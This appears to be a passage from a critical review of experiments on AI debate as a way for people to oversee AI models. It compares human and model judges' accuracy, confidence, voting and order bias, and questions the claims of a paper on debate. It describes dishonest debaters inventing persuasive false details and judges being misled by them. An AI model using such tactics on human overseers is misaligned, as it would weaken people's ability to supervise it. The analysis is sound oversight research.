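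Nobody told the participants this, and each saw only one debate, so they could not have learned the pattern. But anything that made people more willing to believe in new technology would have raised their accuracy. Three rounds of detailed argument about exascale computers may make such machines seem more real, even to someone who can't tell which debater is right. The same team could test this by adding technologies that do not exist, such as a working space elevator. The honest debater would then have to persuade people that the technology did not exist, while the opponent could invent details about it.

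Some of the answers are also debatable. The answer key marks it as true that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs" and false that nobody has yet achieved this. Either answer is defensible, depending on whether printed tissue or a miniature structure counts as an organ. The team wrote the statements from sources it considered reliable and did not ask experts in each field to check them.

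### Confidence and related questions

Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57.4 to 73.4 on the 100-point scale, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence less, from 58.2 to 67.9, and accuracy also rose. Rahman and colleagues had found similar results using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

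Judges' confidence after a debate also somewhat predicted whether they were right. In the October 2026 experiments, people were right about 61% of the time overall, but 75% of the time in the 28% of judgements where their confidence was at least 85. A developer could use only those judgements as training rewards, but would then have no human feedback on most questions, probably including many of the hardest.

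In another condition, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for example, they might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They got 58.4% right, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* presents this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because the result was almost the same as for people who answered the question they had read about. But the difference between the two could be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, and 58.4% was not significantly better than chance. The benefit should also carry over easily here, because every question on a topic depends on the same general fact. For example, someone who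 learns that Concorde carried passengers can answer both questions about supersonic flight.

### Three votes instead of one

Combining judges produced the highest human accuracy. After the experiments, the team sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted their answers as votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3% (p = 0.028 for both kinds of voting).

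Much of this larger gain is arithmetic. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.60 the majority is right about 65% of the time, and at p = 0.45 about 43% of the time. Voting therefore moves accuracy further from 50%, which lowers the starting figure and raises the final one. The formula roughly reproduces the measured results without assuming that groups learned more from debates than individuals did. Weighting votes by confidence produced the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups.

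The votes also came from people in the three conditions combined above, so they are not independent evidence that debate works. They do suggest that a developer who can afford three judges for each question could turn a modest individual advantage into a somewhat larger one, provided that the judges make different mistakes.

Discussing the debate with each other did not make people more accurate. Groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their confidence rose by about five points. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% among people who discussed the debate with two models, but this could be chance.

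Among model judges, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gained little from voting, and panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three. When three copies had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so extra votes add little information. Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). The mixed panels also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

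### People against models

The October 2026 paper's title contrasts people, who benefited from debate, with weaker AI models, which did not. The model judges read the same debates and answered the same questions. These are their results without any instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
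| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

Every model knew far more about these topics than the people did. GPT-5.2 could gain at most 15 points, so its gain of 5.6 points removed 37% of its errors. Debate removed about 20% of errors in the combined human group. Measured by the share of errors removed, which the paper does not use, GPT-5.2 benefited at least as much as people did. The team accepts that models that already knew most of the answers had little room to improve.

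Prior knowledge cannot explain why some judges got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same accuracy as GPT-5.2 and ended with 43% more errors, although that change narrowly missed statistical significance. The three small models had more room to improve than the large ones, but all became less accurate. Their problem was how they read debates, because they strongly preferred whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and only 27.3% when it came second.

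The team also tried to lower the models' starting accuracy by telling each one to hold a true or a false general belief. Averaged over both kinds of instruction, the five large models started at 50% to 54% accuracy, similar to the human judges. Debate then raised accuracy by 9.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.1 points for GPT-4o, but barely changed it for the other three. Both gains were significant and close to the human gain of about 10 points.

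However, telling a judge to believe something false is a poor substitute for using a judge that doesn't know the answer. The prompts told judges to answer from the assigned belief and ignore their general knowledge, but also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. When GPT-5.2 was assigned a false belief, its accuracy fell from 16.7% before the debates to 5.6% after them, although it had improved without one. It may have used the false side's arguments to play its assigned role more thoroughly.

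The contrast in the title therefore reflects both what the judges already knew and what kind of judge they were, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two. Rahman and colleagues found no such contrast on COVID-19 claims. With debate, GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, almost exactly the same as people did, and it scored higher when its prompt gave it a participant's background and beliefs.

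The gap in ability between debater and judge may also matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found gains only where the critic was clearly better than the judge at assessing answers. Claude Opus 4.5 probably had that advantage over people on these topics. However, GPT-5.2 improved even though Claude had much less of an advantage over it, and the small models did not improve despite Claude's large advantage over them.

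A fairer comparison would include open consultancy, human experts who start near 85%, and facts obscure enough that models start near 50% without being told to believe something false. The team did not report how often Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly on its own, but several weaker models scored above 84% alone. People who accepted its own answer would probably have done much better than 58.6%, though they would not have been supervising it.
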